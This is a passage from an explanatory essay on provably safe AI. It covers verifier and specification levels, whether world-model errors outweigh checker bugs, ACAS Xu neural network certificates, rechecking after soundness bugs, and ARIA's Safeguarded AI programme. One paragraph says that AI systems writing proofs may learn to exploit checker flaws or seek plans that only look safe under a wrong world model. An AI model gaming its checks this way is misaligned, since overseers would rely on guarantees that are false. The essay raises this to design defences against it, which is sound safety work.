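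Specifications range from none at level 0 to a complete description of everything humans want at level 7. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, such as φ3, are at level 3.

On the scale for verifiers, ordinary tests and fuzzing reach at most level 5. Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered after running for a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero for a formal proof. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read.

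They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof and people need to understand only those lines. A checker that small is realistic for a simple logic, but one for neural network certificates also needs exact arithmetic, rules for each activation function and a way to read the network file.

### Does the world model matter more than the checker?

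A sceptic could argue that shrinking the software base gains little because the world model is by far the weakest component. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the world model omits something important and a 0.1% chance that the checker has accepted a false proof. A perfect checker would only reduce the total risk from 5.1% to 5%. The ACAS Xu results support this argument. Isac and colleagues found no false "proved" answers with their certificates, while Bak and Tran found collisions almost immediately.

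Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the world model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

One of the collisions that Bak and Tran found took 159 seconds to develop. With one step per second and ε = 0.001, the formula guarantees safety with only about 85% probability. To keep the risk below one in 10,000, ε would have to be about 0.0000006, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish that for human pilots.

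To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a whole set of behaviours and proving that the property holds for each one. The set is hard to choose. If a faster intruder aircraft may manoeuvre freely, no advice can always prevent a collision, so the property is false. If the intruder must fly straight, a proof may be possible, but it would not cover real pilots, who turn. Engineers have to choose a set between these extremes, and no checker can determine whether their choice is realistic.

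Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate world models are possible. At most, it would show that such a model could exist inside an AI system, and people might still be unable to understand or audit it. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

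The 0.1% in the sceptic's calculation covers only accidental errors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the proof search, and a system trained against a checker may learn to exploit its flaws. A small checker that people have verified is the best protection against this, but the same system could search just as hard for plans that look safe only because the world model is wrong.

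Neither the checker nor the world model can make up for flaws in the other. The checker is easier to get right, because its task is purely mathematical and many systems can share one checker, whereas each application needs a new world model. For the ACAS Xu prototype, a better model of encounters would have helped more than a better checker. Once untrusted AI systems write the proofs, using a weak checker would be a mistake even if the world model is imperfect.

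Dalrymple and colleagues also want systems to check the world model at runtime. A monitor on the aircraft could check whether the intruder flies straight and hand control to a backup system if it doesn't. The monitor and the backup would then be part of the trusted computing base. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period, so that the proof has to cover only that period.

### Maintaining the base

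Certificates make a soundness bug found after approval much easier to deal with. The checker runs on the ground, so its developers can fix it without changing the aircraft's software. The operator then runs the stored certificates through the corrected checker, and those that pass are still valid. If one fails, the property may still be true, but the operator needs a new proof or has to withdraw the network.

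This works only if the operator has kept the certificates, the network files and the specifications. Without certificates, someone has to repeat the search, which for one ACAS Xu property took Reluplex 394,517 seconds in total, or more than four days.

Every approval should record the versions of the checker and its libraries, so that operators can identify which approvals are in doubt when a bug is announced. Publishing the details before operators have rechecked gives attackers time to exploit the bug, but waiting too long leaves people relying on guarantees that may be false. The aircraft's loading program also needs to enforce a minimum version number. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old network whose certificate has since failed, because its hash would still match.

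The trust list needs updates. According to Lean's documentation, for instance, Linux 7.1 will fix the sandbox flaw that Comparator's users now have to work around, so they have to know which Linux version they run.

Changing the specification is the most delicate step. The ACAS Xu property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tested violated it. They report that the violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but a supplier could use similar reasoning to excuse a dangerous network.

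The supplier should therefore not be able to change the specification on its own. If a change only makes the specification stricter, the supplier can supply a formal proof that the new version implies the old one. Any other change needs approval from someone who doesn't benefit if the network passes. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public decide what level of risk is acceptable, and they want regulators to be able to challenge the assumptions behind a guarantee.

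The British research funder ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to build tools for world models, specifications and certificates. It also planned an eight-figure grant for a new organisation that would develop AI systems to use these tools, but cancelled it in 2025 because it expected general-purpose AI models to become able to use them anyway. It decided to expand the tools instead. If ARIA is right, many of the proofs will come from models it doesn't control, and the programme will depend even more on its checker.

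Lean has the most active group of independent checkers in late 2026. Joachim Breitner has started a project that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones. A verified kernel for a simpler logic could then check the translation, and the trusted base would no longer need to include the complicated code that let through the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.
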